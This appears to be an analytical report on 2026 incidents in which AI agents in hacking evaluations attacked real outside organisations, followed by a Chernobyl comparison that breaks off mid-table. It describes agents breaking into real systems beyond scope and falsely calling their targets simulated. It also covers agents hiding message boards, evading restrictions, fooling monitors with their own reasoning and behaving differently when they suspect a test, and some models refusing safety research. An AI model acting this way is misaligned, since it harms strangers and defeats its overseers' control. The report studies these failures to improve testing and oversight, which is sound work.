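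Ten models continued from these summaries for up to 50 turns, with a simulator imitating the tools. Each model did 25 runs at every even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 runs in total. The researchers counted a run as a continued attack if the agent completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. By that fairly broad definition, 42% of all runs were continued attacks.

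With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, so its true attack rate under those conditions is very probably above 85%. After about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall.

The other models were less extreme, but five of them often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

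Timing probably helps explain why one plain line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, while 16 clarifications failed in AISI's. Anthropic's line appeared in the latest output, before the agent had published anything. AISI's clarifications came after the agent had begun trying to influence the maintainer, and they were in a long summary that still contained the plan of attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news article on both organisations' October findings, also reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The explicit ban described earlier stopped most of the attacks, more than any of these factual statements did.

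The reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date, though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real, whereas a model that was merely bad at weighing evidence should make mistakes in both directions.

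The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. As the attack went on, the model more often said that the maintainer was simulated. Opus 5, acting as a judge, found that what the agent had seen in the meantime suggested the maintainer had no link to the exercise in 18 runs, and suggested a link in only one. This is good evidence that the attack shaped the model's stated view of the maintainer, though it depends on another model's judgement of what the agent had seen.

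### An operational failure or an alignment failure

Anthropic withdrew its description of the Irregular incidents as closer to operational failures, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now blamed two faults in the models, *biased reasoning*, which means reading evidence selectively to justify an action, and *recklessness*, which means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. Both are failures of alignment, which AISI defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits.

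The earlier view has some merit. The prompts were false, somebody had left the connection open, and a sealed environment would have prevented the attacks. Developers also do much of their training in simulations, so a model that guesses it is in one will often be right. Anthropic found that in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated.

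But the operational explanation does not fit several runs well. Opus 4.7 identified the company it had reached as real. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and Mythos 5 behaved in that test much as it had in Irregular's environment. On October 23, the day AISI released its findings, Anthropic published a second assessment, which covered AISI's test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated that case about as serious as the PyPI incident.

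The later view is a more convincing explanation of why the agents attacked. The open connections let them reach strangers, but most agents with the same access left strangers alone, so access can't be the whole explanation. A developer that only closed the connection would still have the same model when another connection opened.

It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 was mistaken or rationalising. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the agent referred to a simulation, the tools showed an internal signal that something was real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls the evidence weak. The distinction matters for training, but a tester faces much the same risk in both cases, because the model will probably continue after seeing signs that its target is real.

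Anthropic and AISI both have some stake in the answer. Anthropic was assessing its own models. An explanation based on Mythos 5's alignment draws attention away from AISI's decision to leave internet access open, though AISI has since changed its rules on access. Both have arranged for METR to review the transcripts independently.

### Why newer models attack less

In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, described earlier, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns against reading these as rates for ordinary use. It also doubts the exact ranking of the models, which depends on how the automated auditor works.

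Every agent that caused severe harm had first written, correctly, that some part of its environment was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but described the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5, and when they did, they caused severe harm less often.

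Anthropic thinks better training may explain part of the improvement. Its best evidence is a comparison of Mythos 5 with a sister version that shared the first half of its training but then received more tasks designed to teach respect for limits. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the sister version averaged about 2.8, Mythos 5 about 4.1, and their common ancestor about 5.2. Because the two versions had the same starting point, this is much better evidence than a comparison of separately trained models. But the scores come from simulated scenarios, and training on tasks with deliberate obstacles might also make a model better at recognising a test.

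In AISI's 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 wrote that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models did so much more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic says only that training may have contributed, which is compatible with that caution, although XenoSpectrum presents the two positions as a disagreement.

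Replays of the original incidents offer a partial check, because the transcripts come from the real internet and may look less like a test of conduct. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time, which favours the training explanation. But in replays from the point where the research model turned on its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. These replays covered only one turn, and the newer models were continuing another model's work. The evidence therefore suggests a real improvement in Mythos 5.1 and a less dependable one in Opus 5.

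A more direct experiment would change only the agent's suspicion. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The same experiment on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 would help separate the two explanations.

A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack in AISI's challenges, the main reason they gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore less reassuring than the same figure for Opus 5.5, because a more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might have completed an attack.

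UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It also stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. It may have attacked because it had correctly concluded that nobody would get hurt. But it considered real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, so it apparently wasn't certain. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays for this reason. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not the model believed it was in a simulation.

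### Whether models can tell a test from real work

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. Given one sample from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, and the human comparison group would do so about 92% of the time. Models did better with transcripts of agents than with ordinary chats. Current models are probably better at this than the ones tested.

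Testers can respond by making the simulation more realistic. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* presents a case study of whether Anthropic models, including Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The institute built software to simulate such a deployment. To check its realism, the institute asked the models to distinguish the simulated transcripts from those of real use, and none could do so reliably.

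The institute found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and a model that refuses a task has less chance to sabotage it. The early Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5, but both could distinguish test scenarios from deployment when the researchers asked. This seems to conflict with the finding that no model could reliably recognise the imitation, though the two results may come from different comparisons. Either way, a model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognise one.

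A coding assistant is probably one of the easier deployments to imitate, because its developer has real logs to copy and most of the work happens in files. A hacking agent on a simulated internet can check whether it is real by examining certificates, looking up well-known projects and timing the replies. Mythos 5 made several of these checks in AISI's challenges, and reached opposite conclusions in different runs about whether the internet was simulated.

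Agents can also suspect a simulation when there is none. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models. Even at that rate, a company running many agents would see many cases.

### Reading a simulated result

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says the scene is simulated. Their reason is that agents have attacked real people after claiming, with poor justification, that those people were simulated. If testers dismissed every attack that came with such a claim, they would dismiss a simulated version of the behaviour that caused the PyPI incident.

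The advice is sound when the evidence about whether a scene is real is mixed. It is harder to defend when the scene is obviously simulated, because an attack on an obviously fake target shows little about how the agent treats people. A tester can follow the advice and still distinguish these cases by counting every attack, then reporting separately how many came after the agent called its target fake and how good its reasons were.

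| What the agent did in the simulation | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| Attacked a target it described as real | It will probably attack real targets in similar conditions |
| Attacked after calling the target fake on weak evidence | It may make the same mistake outside the test |
| Attacked after finding clear proof of a simulation | It breaks the rules of an exercise, but may be more careful with real people |
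| Held back and wrote that this might be a test of conduct | Very little about unsupervised work |
| Held back because it could not get past an obstacle | Little about restraint, since a more capable agent might have continued |
| Held back because the action was out of scope, with no sign of suspicion | It can respect limits, unless it suspected a test without saying so |

Comparisons within one model are more reliable than the rates themselves. If a simulation contains a clue that it isn't real, the clue is there both with and without an added warning, so the warning's effect may still carry over to live systems. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because one model may notice the clue and another miss it. Simulations are therefore better for learning what makes a given agent stop than for learning which of two agents is safer.

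Simulated tests are least reliable for showing that misconduct is rare. Suppose an agent breaks no limits in 300 simulated runs, but writes in 200 of them that someone may be judging its conduct. Only the other 100 give much evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they rule out rates above about 3%, whereas 300 would have ruled out rates above 1%. Even 3% may be too low a limit, because the agent may have been least suspicious in the scenarios that tempted it least, and it may not have written down every suspicion. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what its challenges were for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of answers, although it had raised the idea in only 2% of runs.

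## Watching, stopping and resuming a test

Finding no misconduct in simulation is weak evidence that misconduct is rare, so testers also have to notice it while a test is running. In 2026 they were slow to notice it, and in several cases someone outside the test noticed first.

### Who noticed first

| Incident | First to notice | When the tester found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut the agents off on July 13 | July 20, nine days after agents first ran commands on its servers |
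| AISI's open cyber ranges | People on GitHub, who recognised the proposed code as malicious | July 28, about three days after the behaviour began |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | PyPI's security system in one case, Anthropic in the other two | July 23–24, up to about three months later |
| Anthropic's January incident | Anthropic | August, about seven months later |

Outsiders can stop one harmful action without being able to stop the agent. In AISI's case, the public warning about the code almost certainly came before the institute's own alert, because the agent replied to the warning while the run was still going. But the person who gave it had no reason to connect the code with a government test. PyPI's system automatically removed Mythos 5's package, but that didn't lead anyone to Anthropic either.

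OpenAI saw signs of trouble inside its own network weeks before July 20. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed around May 26 that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security tool flagged a scan for open services in the research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

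On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's own systems finally exposed the connection, which neither company could easily have made alone. Responders then searched files that agents had stored in an outside account and found Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

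Anthropic found its cases because of OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. It began searching its transcripts on July 23, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by July 24. Without the disclosure, the companies that Claude had broken into might still not know. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and on July 29 Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved too. Irregular's review probably brought Meta's case to light as well. Frontier Security, which ran the Kimi K3 test, reported that case itself.

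### What each kind of monitoring can see

| Kind of monitoring | What it covers | When it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security alerts | Unusual traffic, logins and crashes on the tester's machines | Minutes to days after the activity starts | Harm that looks like ordinary web use |
| Live monitoring of a run | The agent's reasoning, commands and network activity | Before or soon after each action | Actions that the agent's reasoning explains away, or that nobody told the monitor to look for |
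| Transcript review | The whole record of a run, and patterns across runs | Hours to months after the run | Runs that the search leaves out |

AISI's July 28 alert was a general one. AISI reports that its security team saw data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using the network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If the agent had used only ordinary web connections, its messages to the maintainers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

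Another weakness of general alerts is that, in hacking tests, a tool built to spot intruders will also react to an agent attacking its practice target as instructed. That may be why the June 27 alert at OpenAI seemed less serious once responders traced it to a hacking evaluation.

A live monitor, usually another AI model or a set of fixed rules, can do better because it compares what the agent writes and does with the limits of the exercise. Anthropic has built one that looks for an agent aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the incidents, the company had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning,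 but had focused them on the coding agents its staff use rather than on research runs.

Anthropic later tried its new monitors on the incidents and found that the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which checks agents' reasoning after a run for sabotage or extreme recklessness, missed the PyPI case. Because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, the monitor treated this as true and reported that nobody was being harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications like these could make monitoring harder.

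The difference probably comes from what each monitor had to decide. A monitor can use the network log to establish whether an agent has reached the internet. Judging whether an action is reckless requires knowing the circumstances, and a monitor that learns about them from the agent's own reasoning may repeat the agent's mistakes. Testers should therefore give a live monitor the scope of the exercise and the network records, and have it stop the run if there is any contact with an outside system, whatever reason the agent gives.

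OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that assessment knowing what had happened. A page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the run after an alert two weeks before the break-in.

Transcript review comes too late to prevent anything, but it can find what every other method missed. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses,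 and Claude then reviewed those.

The wider search found only the four known incidents, which involved seven runs. There were more than a million flagged transcripts for each serious one. No team of people could have read them all, so the result depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude.

Reviewing only a sample of runs takes much less work but is poorly suited to finding rare events. If six of a tester's runs contain a break-in and the tester reads a random tenth of all the runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the six is about 47%.

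### Why a small trial misses rare events

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who does a few dozen trial runs of an evaluation before the full set would almost certainly see no such cases.

The upper limit that clean runs place on the true incident rate, such as 1% for 300 runs, comes from a formula. If each run independently has the same chance *p* of an incident, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out a rate if it would produce that many clean runs less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 43 clean runs, the limit is 3/43, or about 7%. An agent that breaks into a stranger's system in one run out of 15 could therefore pass a trial of that size.

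The rule also shows how little is known about some of the models in AISI's test. Five of the seven took no out-of-scope action, but they shared 44 runs, an average of about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. (The shortcut gives 33%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

Suppose the true incident rate is 1 in 1,000 runs. A trial of 40 runs will show no incidents about 96% of the time (0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96). A tester who then goes ahead with 100,000 runs should expect about 100 incidents. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs, and developers often have only a few days for testing before a release. A small trial is still worth doing because it can expose a broken task or an open connection, but the tester has to keep the live monitor on for the full set of runs.

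Anthropic confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's test, or 21%. That is nearly 5,000 times the rate of 1 in 23,500, but it doesn't mean that AISI's test was 5,000 times as dangerous, or that Mythos 5 was that much worse than other versions of Claude.

AISI gave every run internet access and used a single difficult challenge, sometimes with a faulty prompt. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were all those in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and they covered several models and many tasks. Presumably most of those agents had no working connection or no reason to look for one. If, for example, the connection was open in only 1,000 of the runs, the rate among those would be 1 in 167.

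The two counts also cover different events. AISI counted any action beyond the scope of the test, including opening an account with an outside service, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations. The runs within each set were not independent of each other either. In four of the six runs Anthropic counted, agents attacked the same company because of the same unlucky name, and some of AISI's agents used what earlier ones had left on GitHub. Neither figure is therefore a good forecast for the next test.

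### Deciding to stop

Alerts are also hard to judge when incidents are rare. Over 141,006 runs, a live monitor that raises a false alarm in only one run out of 1,000 would raise about 141 false alarms and six real alarms, so about 96% of its alerts would be false. Staff who see such a record may reasonably start to expect the next alert to be false too. Similarly, human reviewers of Anthropic's training tasks sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms and left the tasks in use for too long.

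The solution is to decide in advance what to do when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

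This reverses the default of June 27, when the run continued because the evidence did not seem to require stopping it. The new default is better for a hacking test because losing some computing time to a needless pause is preferable to risking harm to strangers. It will work only if responders have the authority to stop an evaluation that colleagues are waiting for. OpenAI has also promised to define who can make that decision and which behaviour must be reported to senior staff. In early July, incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance, though responders had found it more than a week earlier.

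AISI took about an hour to stop the test. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. They ended every run without waiting to find out which ones were involved, and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Only 10 of the 122 runs had gone out of scope, so they stopped many harmless ones, but this was a minor loss.

OpenAI's shutdown took much longer because the agents had spread through its systems. On July 20 responders ended six groups of containers that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running. By July 23 it had shut down the known work involving that family of research models, and on July 25 it halted all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On July 29 it found and shut down one more little-used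 version.

A company that runs thousands of agents needs to know, before an emergency, where each model is running. OpenAI says it is developing tools to find and halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. Rehearsals should include a check for accounts and programs the agent has left behind. Staff should copy the evidence before deleting anything. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face through files it had preserved.

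### Conditions for starting again

OpenAI resumed hacking tests on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken over its package store. The later restarts were slower and came with more conditions.

Before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October, AISI required live monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions, in addition to the internet controls and design review described earlier. The institute describes these changes as the first phase of the work. It has also been auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which is sensible because open internet access had been standard in its hacking tests.

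As of its August report, OpenAI was clearing work with the affected models case by case. Each kind of work needed its own restrictions on the environment, network and prompt, as well as monitoring and review, before it could restart. ExploitGym was still off, and even less risky hacking tests did not restart automatically. This approach is slow, but it avoids the mistake of July 7, when OpenAI restarted everything after a single repair.

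Anthropic's conditions, published on August 31, matter most for the rest of the industry because they apply to outside testers. Anyone who uses their own test software to run hacking evaluations on Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must commit to the conditions. Anthropic says it follows them too.

| Requirement | Fault in 2026 that it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | The open connection in Irregular's environments |
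| The model under test first tries to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision | The hidden route through OpenAI's package store |
| The tester confirms that the task is solvable in principle | Agents that left a task after getting stuck |
| The prompt gives targets and limits as instructions | Prompts that wrongly said there was no internet |
| A live monitor that knows the scope alerts a person and ends the run | Months in which nobody noticed the break-ins |

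The escape attempt is itself risky, so Anthropic wants testers to run it without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Because a full evaluation may include thousands of runs, the company recommends a long series of attempts.

The rule about solvable tasks may be the hardest to follow. A strict reading would exclude many of the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved, unless a person could show that a solution exists. But the hardest tasks are the most useful for finding a strong model's limits. Testers could reserve them for the most tightly sealed environments.

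There is also an exception for evaluations that need the internet. For these, Anthropic and the tester will work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. They are right to check this, but they can only find out by testing the monitor, and even then an agent may misbehave in a way the test didn't cover.

All three organisations wrote their own conditions for restarting and decided for themselves when they had met them, although AISI had help from the NCSC. An outside check before the restart would have been more convincing, particularly at OpenAI, whose first repair had failed within two days.

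### Who must be told

The organisations notified most of the people they had affected fairly quickly once they knew, and much of their disclosure was voluntary. OpenAI went public a day after making the link, Anthropic six days after finding its first three cases, and AISI a week after its alert. They also contacted the companies whose software or sites their agents had misused, including JFrog, PyPI and GitHub.

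The most relevant US law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with the most computing power must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will generally require developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

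The incidents of 2026 fit California's definition poorly. It covers loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking into a company and copying its data does not obviously fall under any of these.

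The part about deception does not apply when the deception happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. This exemption is sensible because a developer that had to report every successful test of deception might run fewer of them. It also seems narrow enough not to cover ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill and was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI. A bill that exempted everything during structured testing would be much worse, because it would exempt all the incidents described here. A better rule would exempt what an agent does inside the test and require a report whenever the agent affects someone outside it.

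The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also commit to filing an initial report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack on Hugging Face looks like such a breach. But the Act generally exempts research before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack. The case for a report is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

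Article 60 of the Act is clearer about tests of high-risk systems on real people. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, an organisation that learns of a breach of personal data it controls generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The companies whose systems Claude had entered could not do this for months because they did not know about the intrusions. Prompt notice from the tester lets the affected organisation report sooner.

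Most other measures are voluntary or still proposals. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in early August, weeks after the break-ins. The Australian guidance is also voluntary. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers, though it hopes best practice will later inform formal standards.

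*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a stricter American proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover cyberattacks and loss of control, among other dangers. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. An examiner with access to alerts could have questioned the decision of June 27 while the run was still going. A reporting deadline would not have helped, because it starts to run only when a company recognises that it has had an incident.

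## The Chernobyl turbine test as a comparison

Early on April 26, 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine tested a safety feature on a working reactor. They had switched off some protections, and the reactor's power had fallen far below the level in their plan. About a minute after the test began, the reactor exploded. The case is useful for judging the AI tests of 2026, partly because investigators later changed their minds about what had gone wrong.

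Those investigators were the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The group's first account, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, came out within five months of the accident. The group relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna, and mostly blamed the plant's operators. In its revised account, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, the group moved much of the blame to the reactor's design. INSAG-7 reprints a long report by a Soviet state commission that had examined the plant's records and design documents.

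### A sensible question about the turbine

A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, so pumps have to keep water flowing through it. If the plant lost its outside electricity, diesel generators would power the pumps, but the generators needed time to start. The designers wanted to cover the gap with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops. The test was meant to show whether the slowing turbine could power the pumps for 40 to 50 seconds.

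The commission thought staff should have settled this before the reactor, Unit 4, entered service in December 1983. Engineers had tried the idea on Unit 3 in 1982, but the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. Engineers tried again in 1984 and 1985. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the power again ran down too quickly in 1985, so the 1986 test used a new voltage regulator design.

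The test needed a turbine running on steam from a reactor. Nuclear Engineering International explains that the staff planned it for just before Unit 4 shut down for maintenance. This was sensible, since the plant was about to lose the reactor's output anyway. But the reactor did not have to keep running once the operators had cut off the steam. INSAG-1 notes that in earlier tests the reactor had shut down automatically at that point. In 1986 the staff kept it running to be able to repeat the test if the first attempt failed, so they accepted part of the risk only for convenience.

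### A plan that reactor specialists did not review

Electrical specialists proposed the test and provided the procedure. They assumed that it could not affect the safety of the reactor, and the plant's staff went ahead without formal approval from its own safety group. The plan had four main steps:

1. Lower the reactor's heat output from 3,200 megawatts (MW) to between 700 and 1,000.
2. Disconnect the emergency cooling system so that it would not start by accident.
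3. Connect four of the eight main water pumps to the turbine and four to the outside supply.
4. Cut off the turbine's steam.

The commission considered it wrong to treat the test as electrical work, because the plan changed the power supply to the reactor's pumps and interfered with its protections. In its view, the test should have had the approval of the reactor's designers and the regulator, though the rules of the time did not require the plant to ask for it. The commission found nothing wrong with the basic idea of the test. It blamed the planners' ignorance of how this type of reactor would behave under the planned conditions.

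The operators did not know about the reactor's most dangerous flaw, and the plant's safety group may not have known either, so a review by that group might not have been enough. The designers did know, which made them the most important reviewers.

### The fall in power and the decision to go on

The operators began lowering the power at 01:06 on April 25. By early afternoon the reactor was at half power, and they had disconnected one of its two turbines. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor stayed at half power until 23:10. The emergency cooling stayed off during the wait, although it didn't need to be.

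Lowering the power makes this kind of reactor harder to control for some hours. A running reactor produces iodine, which gradually decays into xenon-135. Xenon absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators cut the power, the iodine already in the reactor keeps turning into xenon, but fewer neutrons are available to destroy it. The xenon builds up and lowers the power further. To compensate, operators pull out control rods, which also absorb neutrons.

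It is less clear how much the grid's request contributed. The advisory group noted in 1986 that the long wait at half power would have slowed the later build-up of xenon, but in 1992 it listed that wait among the reasons the operators could not reach the planned power level.

At 00:28 the operators switched from one automatic control system to another, and the heat output fell from about 500 MW to 30 MW, roughly 1% of full power. In 1986 the group blamed an operator for failing to enter a setting, but by 1992 it had accepted that there might have been no operator error as such. The commission's report is inconsistent, since it calls the cause unknown in one passage and faults the engineer in another for correcting an imbalance too slowly.

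This was probably the best moment to abandon the test. The reactor was due to shut down anyway, and its chain reaction had almost stopped. But the operators pulled out more rods, raised the power to 200 MW by about 01:00, less than a third of the lowest level in the plan, and carried on. No rule prohibited running the reactor at 200 MW, but the group judged this unapproved change of plan more harshly than anything else the operators did. The commission suggested that the operators made the change because the Soviet system of rewards and penalties favoured production over safety, and staff were used to reaching the set goal at all costs.

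### Why low power was dangerous

In an RBMK reactor, the type used at Chernobyl, water carries away the heat, and graphite blocks slow the neutrons so that they can sustain the chain reaction. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, steam replaces some of the water and absorbs fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction speeds up and produces more heat, which creates more steam.

Engineers call the bubbles voids. The *void coefficient* measures how much a change in the amount of steam speeds up or slows down the chain reaction. If it is positive, more steam speeds the reaction up. Hotter fuel slows the reaction, and at high power this effect normally outweighed the effect of the steam in the RBMK. At low power, with most of the control rods out, the effect of the steam was stronger.

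Running all eight pumps made the reactor even more sensitive. The core was full of water just below boiling point and contained very little steam, so a small rise in power could produce a large increase in steam.

Nobody had studied the reactor's safety at such low power. According to the design documents, if all the water in the core turned to steam, the reaction would speed up at first and then die out. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 showed that it would instead speed up uncontrollably.

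### How the emergency shutdown made things worse

The reactor had 211 control rods, which were supposed to enter the core together in an emergency and stop the reaction. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons, and most had a length of graphite hanging below that section. The graphite kept water out of the rod's channel when the absorbing section was out of the core. The table shows what was in the channel before an emergency shutdown and shortly after it began.

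| Part of the core | Rod fully withdrawn | Rod about 1.25 metres in |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Water | Absorber, which slows the reaction |
| Middle | Graphite | Mostly graphite |
| Bottom | Water, which absorbs some neutrons | Graphite, which absorbs fewer |

A rod that started from the top therefore sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core before slowing it down. This matters little if only a few rods start from the top, but that night nearly all of them did. The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in.

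The operating rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 control rods in the core. Just before the test, the reserve was about eight. Studies after the accident found that with a reserve of seven, the reaction would speed up during the first eight seconds of an emergency shutdown.

The commission found that nobody in the control room had the figure for the low reserve, because staff at another plant calculated it from a magnetic tape after the accident. In 1986 the advisory group had thought that an operator saw the figure on a printout and went ahead anyway. The computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. The operators also thought that the reserve was only for keeping the power even across the core. However, they knew there was a limit, and they had already run the reactor below it for several hours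 the previous morning, when the rules required them to shut it down.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the operators cut off steam to the turbine. The turbine and the four pumps connected to it slowed down. For about half a minute the reactor seemed stable, and the commission found no rise in power.

At 01:23:40 an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. At 0.4 metres a second, the control rods would have taken about three seconds to push out the water beneath them. Three seconds after the engineer pressed the button, alarms signalled a rapid rise in power. The fuel overheated and burst, and steam pressure lifted the reactor's cover, which jammed the rods about halfway down. Explosions then tore the building open.

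### Which disabled protections mattered

The advisory group reversed several of its findings about the protections and rules that the operators had supposedly ignored.

| Issue | The group's view in 1986 | The group's view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
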